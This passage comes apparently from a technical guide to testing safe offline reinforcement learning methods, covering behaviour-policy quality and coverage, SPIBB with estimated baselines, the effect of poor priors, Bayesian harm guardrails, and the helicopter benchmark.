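One defence of basing the behaviour policy on the true values is that real doctors and engineers know enough to avoid most bad actions, so a policy unrelated to those values would be unrealistic too. But their knowledge has gaps and systematic errors, which the generator's random errors don't reproduce.

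Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, built the behaviour policy, then added a second goal to the environment before collecting the data. The new goal also gives a reward of 1 and is placed in a randomly chosen state. It is always easier to reach than the original goal, which was put in the hardest state to reach, but the behaviour policy still directs the agent to the original one.

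They said they did this to show that their softened version of SPIBB is less conservative than the original but still safe. Scholl and colleagues said the hidden knowledge was the reason for their own second goal.

Nadjahi and colleagues found that, with the second goal and η = 0.9, the ordinary learner and RaMDP had the best mean performance. Without the second goal, the ordinary learner had come behind both SPIBB methods. The ordinary learner and RaMDP still failed in the worst 1% of runs, while the SPIBB methods remained safe. The ranking by mean performance therefore seems to depend on the behaviour policy being nearly optimal, but the safety result doesn't. Hidden knowledge may not fully explain the change in ranking, because the second goal also leaves much more room for improvement, which favours less cautious methods.

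After such a change, η no longer describes the behaviour policy. A policy built at η = 0.9 for the old environment may be far from optimal in the new one. The experimenter should recompute the optimal and uniform policies and report

η′ = (ρ(π_b) − ρ(π_u)) / (ρ(π*) − ρ(π_u))

in the final environment.

Adding a second goal also makes the behaviour policy flawed in an unusual way, because the policy still has an excellent route to the first. The experimenter can instead build the policy from an inaccurate model by perturbing the true transition probabilities, finding the optimal policy in the perturbed model, softening it, and using it in the true environment. This resembles a situation that Laroche and colleagues describe as typical, in which someone trains a policy in a simulator and then runs it in the real system. The size of the perturbation controls how inaccurate the model is.

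### A behaviour policy written by hand

Scholl and colleagues' hand-written policy for Wet Chicken aims for the middle of the river as a compromise between two trade-offs. Going too far downstream risks a fall, but staying upstream earns little. One bank has strong turbulence, and the other has a strong current. The policy's performance corresponds to η = 0.41 on the scale used for the random environments.

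A handwritten policy doesn't copy the optimal values, but its designers still knew how the river works, and their one guess may be unusually good or bad. Experimenters can easily write several policies that aim for different squares and repeat the experiment with each.

Wet Chicken also shows that coverage can change a lot while quality hardly changes. With five actions and 10% random choices, the policy takes each action it doesn't prefer 2% of the time. In a separate experiment, Scholl and colleagues raised the random share to 20%, which doubles that rate to 4%. Performance fell only from 29.8 to 29.5, about 1% of the performance gap between the uniform and optimal policies. The ordinary learner would have about twice as many observations of the rare actions, but the floor would be almost the same.

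### Measuring quality and coverage

In *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2022) propose measuring trajectory quality by the average return of the trajectories in the dataset. They measure state-action coverage by the number of different state-action pairs, compared with a reference dataset. They found that ordinary methods from the deep Q-network family, which train a neural network to estimate action values, need high coverage. Methods that keep the new policy close to the data did well when either measure was high. When quality was high, imitation did about as well as the best offline methods, or better.

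This coverage measure has a serious weakness for tests of caution because it treats a pair with one observation the same as a pair with a thousand. A dataset containing every pair exactly once would have complete coverage, but the ordinary learner would overestimate the value of any pair whose single outcome was lucky. On the SPIBB grid, the first few observations of a rare action can make the learner more likely to fail. A better measure for these tests is therefore the share of relevant pairs with at least, say, ten observations.

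Theoretical work often uses a ratio instead. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends on a pair, and d_D(s, a) the corresponding share in the data. Then

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a).

If a state appears in the data as often as π visits it, but π's preferred action is taken there only 2% of the time, the ratio for that state-action pair is 50. If the data came from uniform choices among four actions, it would be 4. A low C(π*) means the data cover the optimal policy well, which a cautious method needs in order to find that policy. The experimenter should also compute C for the ordinary learner's policy, because caution should help most when that value is high and C(π*) is low. Since C is a maximum, a single unimportant pair can make it huge, so the experimenter should report the counts too.

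Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, show how much the collection method can matter. In ExORL, their approach, agents explore simulated environments without reward for the final task. ExORL then adds the task's reward to the recorded transitions and trains a policy on them. On these data, ordinary learners not modified for offline use matched or outperformed methods designed for fixed datasets. Buckman and colleagues similarly found that the ordinary learner did well on data from random play.

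These results are a good reason to collect exploratory data wherever this is harmless and requires few resources. They are weaker evidence against cautious methods, because operators who need a safe method usually can't let an agent explore freely. An experiment that uses exploratory data to represent the records of a gas turbine would make the ordinary learner look much safer than it is.

In constrained online learning, some agents learn a set of safe states from recorded demonstrations and then explore only within it. If the demonstrations never approach the best states, a cautious agent may never reach those states. The agent may also misjudge the edge of the safe set if the demonstrations include too few failures. A test of such a method should vary the number of demonstrations and how diverse they are.

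### When the behaviour policy is unknown

Where no record of the behaviour policy's action probabilities exists, SPIBB has to work with an estimate. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities from the data:

π̂_b(a|s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of transitions that start in state s. In states with no data, they use the uniform policy.

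SPIBB relies most on its estimate of the behaviour policy where data are scarce, which is also where that estimate is poorest. Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action 2% of the time in a state that the dataset visits ten times. There is an 82% chance that the action never appears in those visits, in which case SPIBB never takes it in that state. Otherwise the action's estimated probability is at least 10%, and SPIBB takes a poorly understood action at least five times as often as the behaviour policy did.

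Simão and colleagues prove that a guarantee survives, with a larger margin and a lower confidence level. If the original method has margin ζ with probability 1 − δ, the version with an estimated policy has margin

ζ + (2R_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2n) )

with probability 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of trajectories, and δ′ is the error probability allowed for the estimate. No setting of the algorithm can remove the extra term. Otherwise, as they point out, someone could take an empty dataset, claim that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a guaranteed improvement on that policy.

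In the random environments with 50 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, the extra term at δ′ = 0.05 is about 15.6 for 2,000 trajectories. Returns in these environments cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative. Reducing the extra term to 0.1 would take about 49 million trajectories.

The experiments were much more encouraging. Simão and colleagues ran 250,000 random environments at η = 0.9, and both SPIBB and its softened version performed slightly better on average with the estimated behaviour policy than with the true one. They suggest that errors in the estimate partly help. An error that makes a good action more likely improves the new policy, and when an error makes a bad action more likely, the algorithm can often plan a route around that state. The estimate also leaves out actions that never appeared in the data, which are mostly bad when the behaviour policy is nearly optimal.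 On very small datasets, however, SPIBB's worst runs were about as poor as those of the estimated policy itself.

In the helicopter task, where no state occurs twice, they estimated the behaviour policy either with a neural network or with approximate counts from similar states. The table shows how often each method beat the behaviour policy's average score of 2.27 across 1,000 datasets of each size. The last column gives the 1% quantile, the score that 99% of runs exceeded.

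| Method | Beat behaviour policy, 3,000 transitions | Beat behaviour policy, 10,000 transitions | 1% quantile, 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true policy | 92.8% | 99.2% | 2.39 |
| SPIBB, network estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| SPIBB, count estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% | 1.75 |
| Softened SPIBB, true policy | 99.0% | 100% | 2.82 |
| Softened SPIBB, network estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% | 2.47 |
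| Softened SPIBB, count estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | 0.6% | 87.6% | 0.23 |
| Ordinary learner | 0.1% | 7.6% | −1.00 |

With 10,000 transitions, estimating the behaviour policy harmed performance fairly little. With 3,000, SPIBB failed to beat the behaviour policy in about 42% of runs when it used the network estimate, compared with 7% when it had the true policy. Every version did far better than the ordinary learner, but an experiment that gave SPIBB the true policy would badly underestimate its failure rate for a user with a small dataset and no access to that policy.

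Real records can also lack information that these estimates assume they contain. For example, a doctor may respond to an unrecorded symptom, so the same recorded state covers patients who need different treatments. The estimated policy then chooses among those treatments at random and may do worse than the doctor. An experimenter can simulate this by letting the behaviour policy see a variable that is hidden from every learner, then comparing the estimated policy's performance with the behaviour policy's.

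### Varying quality and coverage separately

The η generator can't vary quality and coverage independently, because its poorer policies are also more random. To separate the two, the experimenter can start with a deterministic policy π_0 and mix in some random actions:

π_b = (1 − ε)π_0 + επ_u.

With k actions, the policy takes each action it doesn't prefer with probability ε/k. To set the policy's quality, the experimenter starts from the optimal policy of a slightly inaccurate model and replaces its action with a random one in more and more states until π_b reaches the target performance in the true environment. Raising ε usually lowers performance, so the experimenter corrects the actions in some of those states to return to the target. For example, behaviour policies with ε at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3 could all have η = 0.5.

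This can't produce a nearly optimal policy that also takes many random actions. To combine a strong floor with random data, the experimenter can use one policy as the floor and collect the data differently, as in the grid experiment with random data. The strong policy remains the floor and SPIBB's fallback, while a chosen share of the transitions comes from uniformly random actions. SPIBB's proof assumes that the behaviour policy collected the data, so these runs test SPIBB's performance but not its guarantee. Importance sampling needs the action probabilities of the policy that actually collected each trajectory.

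The number of transitions should stay the same throughout. A policy with more random actions may also visit different states, so the experimenter should check that coverage changed by counting the observations of the relevant pairs before training. The table gives the results to expect, based on the experiments so far.

| Behaviour policy | Narrow coverage | Wide coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Good alternatives are rare in the data, so cautious methods tend to keep a bad policy | The ordinary learner does well on average and is usually safe |
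| Strong | Caution helps most in the worst runs | The ordinary learner is probably safe with moderate data, and caution adds less |

Each combination of η and ε needs many environments and several behaviour policies, because two policies with the same values can make their mistakes in different places. For example, a weak policy may sample the important actions poorly if it makes its mistakes next to the goal rather than far from it.

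Users can then compare their own records with these combinations. The logs of a well-run chemical plant probably have high returns and few unusual actions, so the results for a strong policy with narrow coverage are the most relevant. Records from a randomised trial are closer to the wide-coverage case, where the ordinary learner may be good enough.

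## Testing methods under a poor prior

Bayesian methods combine data with a prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible model before seeing any data. Tests of caution deliberately use little data, so the prior can influence the result more than the observations do. A method that is safe under a good prior may therefore be unsafe under a poor one.

### Four kinds of prior

An accurate prior matches the distribution the experimenter draws environments from. A vague prior spreads its weight so thinly that a few observations outweigh it. A confident but wrong prior gives the truth very little weight. An excluding prior gives the truth no weight, so no amount of data can correct it.

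Suppose each action has an unknown probability of causing harm, and a user will accept only actions with a probability below 10%. One action truly causes harm 20% of the time, and the dataset contains 20 trials of it, 4 of them harmful. The Beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes, so Beta(a, b) works like a imaginary harmful trials and b imaginary harmless ones. After h harms in n real trials, the updated distribution, called the posterior, has the mean

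(a + h) / (a + b + n).

With a Beta(1, 1) prior this is 5/22, or about 23%. With a confident Beta(1, 99) prior it is 5/120, or about 4%.

A cautious method would use an upper credible limit instead of the mean. Under the posterior, the true rate has a 5% probability of exceeding the 95% limit. The table is for an experimenter who draws each action's true rate from Beta(4, 16), so Beta(4, 16) is the accurate prior. The last column shows the mean after 2,000 trials with 400 harms.

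| Prior | Mean, 20 trials | 95% upper limit, 20 trials | Mean, 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate: Beta(4, 16) | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| Vague: Beta(1, 1) | 23% | 38% | 20% |
| Confident but wrong: Beta(1, 99) | 4.2% | 7.5% | 19% |
| Excluding: every rate from 0 to 5% equally likely | 4.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Under the confident prior, the upper limit is 7.5%, so the cautious method accepts the dangerous action. It would also accept the action with a 99% limit, which is 9.4%. The posterior probability that the rate is 20% or more is only about one in ten million. The limit includes a margin for the method's uncertainty, but this margin is too small because the prior has made the method wrongly certain. An ordinary learner with no prior estimates the rate as 4/20, or 20%, and refuses the action, so it is safer than the cautious method in this case.

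After 20 trials, the confident prior and the excluding prior give almost the same mean, but they diverge with more data. If harm continues at the same rate, the confident prior's upper limit passes 10% at about 40 trials, while the excluding prior's estimate never rises above 5%. An experiment therefore needs several dataset sizes to show whether a method recovers from a bad prior.

A prior can also make the estimated harm rate too high. Under Beta(50, 50), an action with no harms in 20 trials still has an estimated rate of 42%. A method with this prior would be safe but would refuse almost every action.

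A uniform prior can be strong. In an environment with 50 states, a Dirichlet prior with one imaginary transition to each next state adds 50 imaginary observations to every state-action pair. After ten real observations of a pair, the data get only a sixth of the weight.

### Which methods a poor prior can favour

Testing under a poor prior can favour a safe method only if the method's protection doesn't depend on that prior. SPIBB can plan with a model that includes a bad prior and still take rare actions no more often than the behaviour policy does, as long as its threshold counts only real observations. If the program also counts the prior's imaginary observations, a Beta(1, 99) prior adds 100 to an action's count, which is enough to pass any ordinary threshold. RaMDP's penalty has the same weakness. In high-confidence policy improvement, a bad prior may produce a bad candidate, but the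 test on held-out trajectories doesn't use the prior. In the harm example, an exact 95% confidence limit based only on the 20 trials would be about 40%.

PAC-Bayesian methods use a prior but give performance bounds that hold even if the prior is wrong. In *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012) derived such bounds for learning from fixed datasets. In their experiments, the method benefited from informative priors and, unlike standard Bayesian methods, ignored misleading ones. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the main use of these bounds is to choose between the estimate from the data alone and the Bayesian posterior.

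These limits still hold under a bad prior, but they are looser. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a prior far from every good policy can make them uninformative even with abundant data. A uniform prior is a sensible baseline. In a bandit benchmark from *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), no prior fitted to the data gave a higher reward or a better guaranteed minimum than a uniform one.

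Changing the prior can reverse the ranking of methods, so an experiment that tests only one prior could produce either ranking. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) compares online learners over 100,000 runs. Its misleading prior is uniform, with a considerable number of imaginary observations, although the true transition probabilities are not uniform. POT, which had done best under reasonable priors, did worst under this one. VBRB, which gives up some Bayesian performance for a guarantee of its own, went from worst to best.

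SPIBB may beat a Bayesian learner that has a bad prior only because SPIBB does not use the prior. The comparison should therefore include an ordinary learner with no prior. If that learner does as well as SPIBB, avoiding the bad prior was enough to produce the advantage, and SPIBB's caution did not improve performance further.

### A limit on harm across plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study guardrails that check each action just before the agent takes it and block it if the risk of harm is too high. They call each possible model of the world a theory. Each theory implies a probability of harm for a given action, but nobody knows which theory is true. Their guardrail uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that are still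 plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps the theory at rank n if

P(τ_n | D) ≥ α · Σ_{m ≤ n} P(τ_m | D),

where D is the data and α is a setting between 0 and 1. A theory stays in the set if it holds at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The table gives an invented example.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Share of the weight down to its rank |
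|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1% | 1.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 5% | 0.33 |
| C | 0.08 | 20% | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | 90% | 0.02 |

At α = 0.1 the guardrail keeps A and B, so its limit on the probability of harm is 5%. At α = 0.05 it also keeps C and the limit is 20%, and at α = 0.01 it keeps all four and the limit is 90%. The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 5.5%, so at α = 0.1 the limit is slightly lower than the average, even though it is meant to be cautious.

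The guarantee requires

α < δ · P(τ*),

where P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm then never exceeds the guardrail's limit, for any action at any time. The proof rests on how far the true theory's posterior weight can fall through bad luck. Bengio and colleagues show that the probability of its ever falling below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. Otherwise its weight stays above α, so the true theory stays in the set, and the highest probability of harm in the set is at least the true one. The observations need not be independent, so the agent can choose its actions in the light of earlier results.

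The lower the prior weight on the truth, the more actions the guardrail must block to keep this guarantee. At δ = 0.05, a true theory with a prior weight of 0.01 requires α below 0.0005. The guardrail must then block an action if any theory with a posterior weight of 1 in 2,000 predicts too much harm. If the prior weight is one in a million, α must be below 0.00000005, and a theory with a weight of 1 in 20 million can block an action. With so many theories in the set, at least one will probably predict too much harm from almost any action.

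More data can remove the mistaken theories. A rival that starts out as probable as the leading theory is removed when the data favour the leader by about 2,000 to 1 for 0.01, or about 20 million to 1 for one in a million. Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so reaching the higher ratio takes only about 2.2 times as many observations. More data helps only when the theories make different predictions about the data. Bengio and colleagues note that some theories may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from safe actions.

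The user also has to choose α without knowing the prior weight of the truth. Someone who assumes a weight of 0.01 might set α to 0.0004. If the weight is really one in a million, the theorem's limit on the probability of failure is α/P(τ*), or 400, which is no guarantee.

The results in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* assume a sufficiently broad prior. A broader prior is less likely to exclude the truth, but it divides its weight among more theories. With a million equally weighted theories, α must be below δ divided by a million.

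Bengio and colleagues also derive a simpler rule for independent observations. It multiplies each theory's posterior weight by its probability of harm and uses the theory with the highest product. In the invented example this is D, at 0.018, so the limit is 90%. The rule's guarantee holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify the amount.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list v* of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An action's mean reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each reward includes normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The experimenters drew all the lists at random for each episode.

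The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold E, which is about the average mean reward of the best action. An action whose mean reward equals E therefore causes an explosion half the time. This puts reward in conflict with safety, as when a company's most profitable choice is also its most dangerous.

The agent starts with a uniform prior over all 1,024 possible hidden lists and updates it after every reward. It chooses randomly among the allowed actions, favouring those with higher expected reward. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a cut-off C. The episode also ends if the guardrail blocks every action, or after 25 steps. The table shows the results of 10,000 episodes for each guardrail, with explosions listed as deaths.

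| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference that knows the true theory | Near zero at low C, frequent at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | Zero at low C, frequent at higher C | Generally lower than the reference |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks anything | Higher, until early deaths begin to reduce it at C = 0.1 |
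| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes more | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes less |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost everything |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |

The reference fails at C = 0.1 because small risks accumulate. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the chance of death below 5% per episode, C would have to be about 0.002. An experimenter should base the cut-off on the acceptable risk over a whole episode.

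These results don't show a clear advantage for the plausible set over the posterior average. At intermediate values of α, neither was consistently better, and the settings that prevented most deaths also prevented most of the reward. The guarantee didn't apply at most settings. Each hidden list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005.

In another experiment, an agent chose actions uniformly at random, with no blocking and no deaths. Bengio and colleagues checked how often the limit was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But among actions with a true harm probability of 50%, a large α usually gave a limit that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions. A test should therefore report errors separately for the actions that matter most.

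The agent's prior was accurate in all of these experiments, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent assumed. With an accurate prior, the posterior average is correct by construction, so 5% of the actions to which it assigns a 5% risk explode in the long run. This is the best possible case for the posterior average, so these experiments can't show whether the plausible set protects better when the prior is wrong.

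The guarantee also fails if the prior excludes the truth. Bengio and colleagues describe a prior with only two theories, which can be read as harm rates of 10% and 90%, when the true rate is 50%. Chance runs of outcomes keep shifting almost all of the posterior's weight from one theory to the other, forever. While that weight is on 10%, a guardrail based on the posterior would allow an action that causes harm half the time.

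A small change would test a confident but wrong prior. The agent could assume that each entry of the hidden list has a 10% chance of being 1, while the experimenter still draws each entry with a 50% chance of being 1. A true list with five ones would then have a prior weight of 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about six in a million. Fewer ones mean lower rewards, so this agent would underestimate the risk of explosion at first.

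### How a prior made unseen actions attractive

Scholl and colleagues used DUIPI with a Dirichlet prior, which gives an estimate and a standard deviation even for an action with no observations. So DUIPI could choose actions that never appeared in the data, until they patched it.

Suppose an action either succeeds or fails, and the prior is Beta(1, 1). An unseen action has an estimated success rate of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.29. An action with 40 successes in 100 trials has an estimate of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05. DUIPI subtracts ξ standard deviations from each estimate. At ξ = 0.1, this gives 0.47 for the unseen action and 0.40 for the known one, so DUIPI chooses the unseen action. It chooses the known one only if ξ is above about 0.41. The prior is uncertain about the unseen action, but still too optimistic if most untried actions are bad.

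The patch, which bars unseen actions wherever possible, worked because it checks the data rather than the posterior. It doesn't help with actions observed only once or twice, because their estimates still depend mostly on the prior. An experiment should run DUIPI with and without the patch under several priors, to show how much of its safety comes from the patch.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

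*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can ask for help from a mentor, who could be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. At each step it may instead let the mentor act. It does this when the mentor seems likely to earn much more reward, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

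They prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove a safety result about any event E that has never happened, such as a particular disaster, within limits on how hard it is to compute whether E has occurred. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

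Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. c_E is the weight of a disaster model divided by the weight of the true environment. The disaster model matches the true environment until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both models predict the same data, so the agent's observations can't distinguish them. If β is high enough, the disaster model stays in the agent's set of models, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The designers therefore don't have to describe the disaster in advance.

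If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, a 95% guarantee requires β to be at least 99.995%. If w(μ) is one in a million, with the same c_E, β must be at least 99.9999995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, because the resulting data would raise the weight of the truth. This should help with a confident but wrong prior. It cannot raise c_E, and it does not help if the prior excludes the truth, but their proofs assume that the prior includes it.

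The agent is mainly a theoretical construction. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates its policy, but it is practical only for very simple sets of models. A reduced exploding bandit, with a few dozen theories and a short planning horizon, might be a feasible first test. The experimenter should count how often the agent asks for help, because an agent that always asks is as safe as its mentor without having learned anything. The agent it is compared with should have the same mentor. Testing whether the agent stops asking when the prior excludes the truth would be especially useful, because the decision to ask depends on the posterior computed from that prior.

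### How much a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the cost of a wrong prior in online learning. They mainly study Thompson sampling, which draws one model at random from the posterior at each step and takes the best action in that model. Compared with the same algorithm using the correct prior, the loss of total reward over H steps is at most

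2H² · ε · B.

B is the largest possible difference between the mean rewards of two actions, and ε is the total variation distance between the priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. With H = 10, ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. At 50 steps the limit equals the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the limit, so no general limit can be much tighter.

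Their proof also implies that the wrong prior changes the probability of any event during the H steps, including harm, by at most 2Hε. At ε = 0.001 and 25 steps, that is 5 percentage points. The limit is uninformative when the prior is badly wrong. For example, the distance between Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 99) is about 0.94, so the limit exceeds 100 percentage points even for a single step.

The result covers algorithms whose choices change only gradually with the posterior. A guardrail with a cut-off can change abruptly, because a tiny drop in a theory's weight may exclude the only one that predicted harm. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a small error in the prior has a small effect on a guardrail.

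Simchowitz and colleagues simulated ten-step tasks with six actions, some of which had closely related rewards. They compared a learner given the correct prior with one whose prior treated the actions as unrelated and equally good on average. Learners that estimated the prior from earlier tasks soon outperformed the one with the wrong prior. However, the performance of a learner that estimated only the average rewards levelled off far below that of one that also estimated how the rewards were related. Tests should therefore include priors with correct averages but wrong relationships between actions.

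An online learner with a long enough horizon can recover from any prior that gives the truth some weight, but a learner with a fixed dataset has no such chance.

### Varying the prior while the data stay fixed

The experimenter should generate and save the datasets, then train every method on the same datasets under each prior. That way, a difference in results between two priors can't come from chance differences in the data. Online agents complicate this, because the prior affects which actions they take and so which data they see. For guardrails, the experimenter can record episodes from a uniformly random agent and run every guardrail on the same recorded decisions. The experimenter can then run live episodes to see how the guardrail and the agent affect each other.

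The experimenter can control the error in the prior by giving each harm rate a Beta(mq, m(1 − q)) prior, where q is the average rate that the prior assumes and m is its strength in imaginary trials. After n real trials, the prior's weight in the posterior mean is m/(m + n). With Beta(1, 99) and 20 real trials, this is 100/120, or 83%. If the true rates come from Beta(4, 16), whose average is 20%, the experimenter could vary q from 1% to 60% and m from 2 to 200, to check whether the method becomes unsafe when q is below 20% or useless when q is above it. The same approach works for transition probabilities with a Dirichlet prior.

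Every other setting, such as α, C, ξ or N∧, should stay the same for all priors, because retuning the method for each prior could hide the damage caused by a poor one.

Some runs must use environments that the prior excludes. In the exploding bandit, the experimenter could add an eleventh feature that the agent's theories omit and that raises the mean reward of some actions by 1. An action with a mean reward 2 below the threshold explodes 2.3% of the time, but the hidden feature would raise this to 16%. The agent might attribute the extra reward to other features, which would correct its estimates for some actions but not for others. In a grid, the chance of slipping could depend on a variable that no model includes, such as the weather. The experimenter should increase the hidden effect in steps from zero, where the prior is still accurate, to show whether failures rise gradually or suddenly.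 Results from these runs need to be reported separately because a few excluded environments would hardly change an overall average.

The comparison should include an ordinary learner with the same prior, an ordinary learner with no prior, and at least one safe method that relies only on real counts. If the safe method and the ordinary learner with the same prior start to fail at the same values of q and m, the caution gives no protection against that error. If the safe method stays above the floor at values where that learner falls below it, its protection comes at least partly from something other than the prior. For each method, the experimenter should report the smallest error at which failures exceed δ, so users can judge whether their own prior might be that wrong.

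## Moving to large and continuous environments

When states are continuous, like the position and velocity of a helicopter, almost every state-action count is zero. Rounding the state values doesn't help much. The helicopter task used by Laroche and colleagues has four state variables and nine actions, so splitting each variable into ten ranges would give 90,000 state-action pairs. A dataset of 10,000 transitions would then average about one observation for every nine pairs.

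### What changes when states cannot be counted

A neural network can learn from such data because it generalises, estimating an action's value from what happened in similar states. But it also estimates values for actions that the dataset never shows in any similar state, and some of these estimates will be far too high. An ordinary table-based learner has protection against this because it can give unseen actions a pessimistic value, but a network has no separate entries to set. An ordinary deep learner may therefore fail for a reason that has little to do with lucky observations.

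Safe methods need a substitute for the count of observations. One option is a pseudo-count, which adds up the observations from similar states. Another is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function, gives a margin of error at every point but requires assumptions about how smooth the function is. An experiment that uses any of these substitutes tests both the uncertainty estimate and the safety mechanism that uses it.

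Proofs often stop applying too. SPIBB's safety theorem assumes a finite number of states and exact counts. High-confidence policy improvement needs neither, because its importance weights depend only on action probabilities. However, Laroche and colleagues point out that the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

Vignola and colleagues do prove a guarantee for continuous states, and their assumptions show how much it takes. The user must have an initial model of the system with a known limit on its error, and must know that at least one policy is safe in every model within that limit. The algorithm checks each policy in a sample of possible models, and the proof requires at least one of them to be within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere. (This ζ is unrelated to the performance margin in safe policy improvement.) The algorithm lowers the cost limit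 by

ζ · √d · T² · C_max / σ,

where d is the number of state variables, T the number of steps, C_max the highest cost of one step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With d = 4, T = 100, C_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 200,000ζ. To lower the limit by no more than 10, when the highest possible cost is 100, ζ must be at most 0.00005. The number of models needed rises steeply as ζ shrinks. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer models are enough in practice, but a run with fewer models no longer has the guarantee.

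Their experiments compare the full method with the same kind of learner that enforces the cost limit only in the average model. On two simulated balancing tasks, the average-model learner violated the limit, while the full method stayed within it throughout training. On a remote-controlled race car, where the method used an ensemble of networks and the proof no longer applied, the average-model learner again had higher costs. These comparisons are good evidence that allowing for uncertainty helps, but they are averages of five runs in simulation and three on the car, too few to measure how often the method fails.

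Finally, exact scores are usually no longer available, and because the optimal performance is often unknown, neither is normalised performance.

### The helicopter experiment

In the task that Laroche and colleagues designed, a helicopter starts in one corner of a square field with a random velocity and tries to land at the opposite corner. The state consists of its position and velocity along two axes, with the field one unit wide. The nine actions combine backward, zero or forward thrust on each axis. The reward arrives only at the end, when the helicopter leaves the field at a distance D from the target:

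reward = 1/D − 4, but never below −1 or above 10.

Landing within 0.07 of the target earns the full reward of 10, landing 0.25 away earns nothing, and landing a third of the field away or more earns −1. Flying too fast also ends the run with −1. One step of thrust changes the velocity by 0.1, and the random change in velocity has a standard deviation half as large, 0.05.

The behaviour policy was a network trained by trial and error, stopped before it had finished learning and made partly random. The ordinary learner was a deep Q-network (DQN). To train it, the program repeatedly moves the network's estimate for a recorded action towards

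r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. SPIBB-DQN changes this target to

r + γ · [ Σ over rare a′ of π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′, a′) + p(s′) · max over other a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where p(s′) is the total probability that the behaviour policy gives to the actions that are not rare. With the four actions in the earlier SPIBB table, the ordinary target would carry back a next-state value of 4.0, based entirely on the poorly sampled action a4. SPIBB-DQN's target would carry back 3.0.

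To decide which actions are rare, Laroche and colleagues used the pseudo-count

Ñ(s, a) = Σ over i with a_i = a of max(0, 1 − ‖s − s_i‖),

where ‖s − s_i‖ is the straight-line distance between the current state and a recorded one. An observation from the same state counts as 1, one from a distance of 0.2 counts as 0.8, and one from a distance of 1 or more counts as nothing.

This measure makes sense for the helicopter task, since helicopters with similar positions and velocities respond similarly to thrust. It could fail badly in other settings. If the field were a metre wide and the program recorded position in centimetres, almost every pseudo-count would be zero and SPIBB would copy the behaviour policy. Distances between camera images would be even less reliable, because a slight turn of the camera changes most of the pixels. The measure also adds up weak evidence. A hundred observations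 at a distance of 0.95 count as five, although they come from very different situations, and more observations of that kind would not correct the error.

Laroche and colleagues tested datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, with 300 runs for each setting. The ordinary learner was much worse than the behaviour policy on average, and its 10% CVaR was the worst possible. SPIBB-DQN clearly improved on the behaviour policy, in average performance at thresholds of 1 or more and in 10% CVaR at thresholds of 8 or more.

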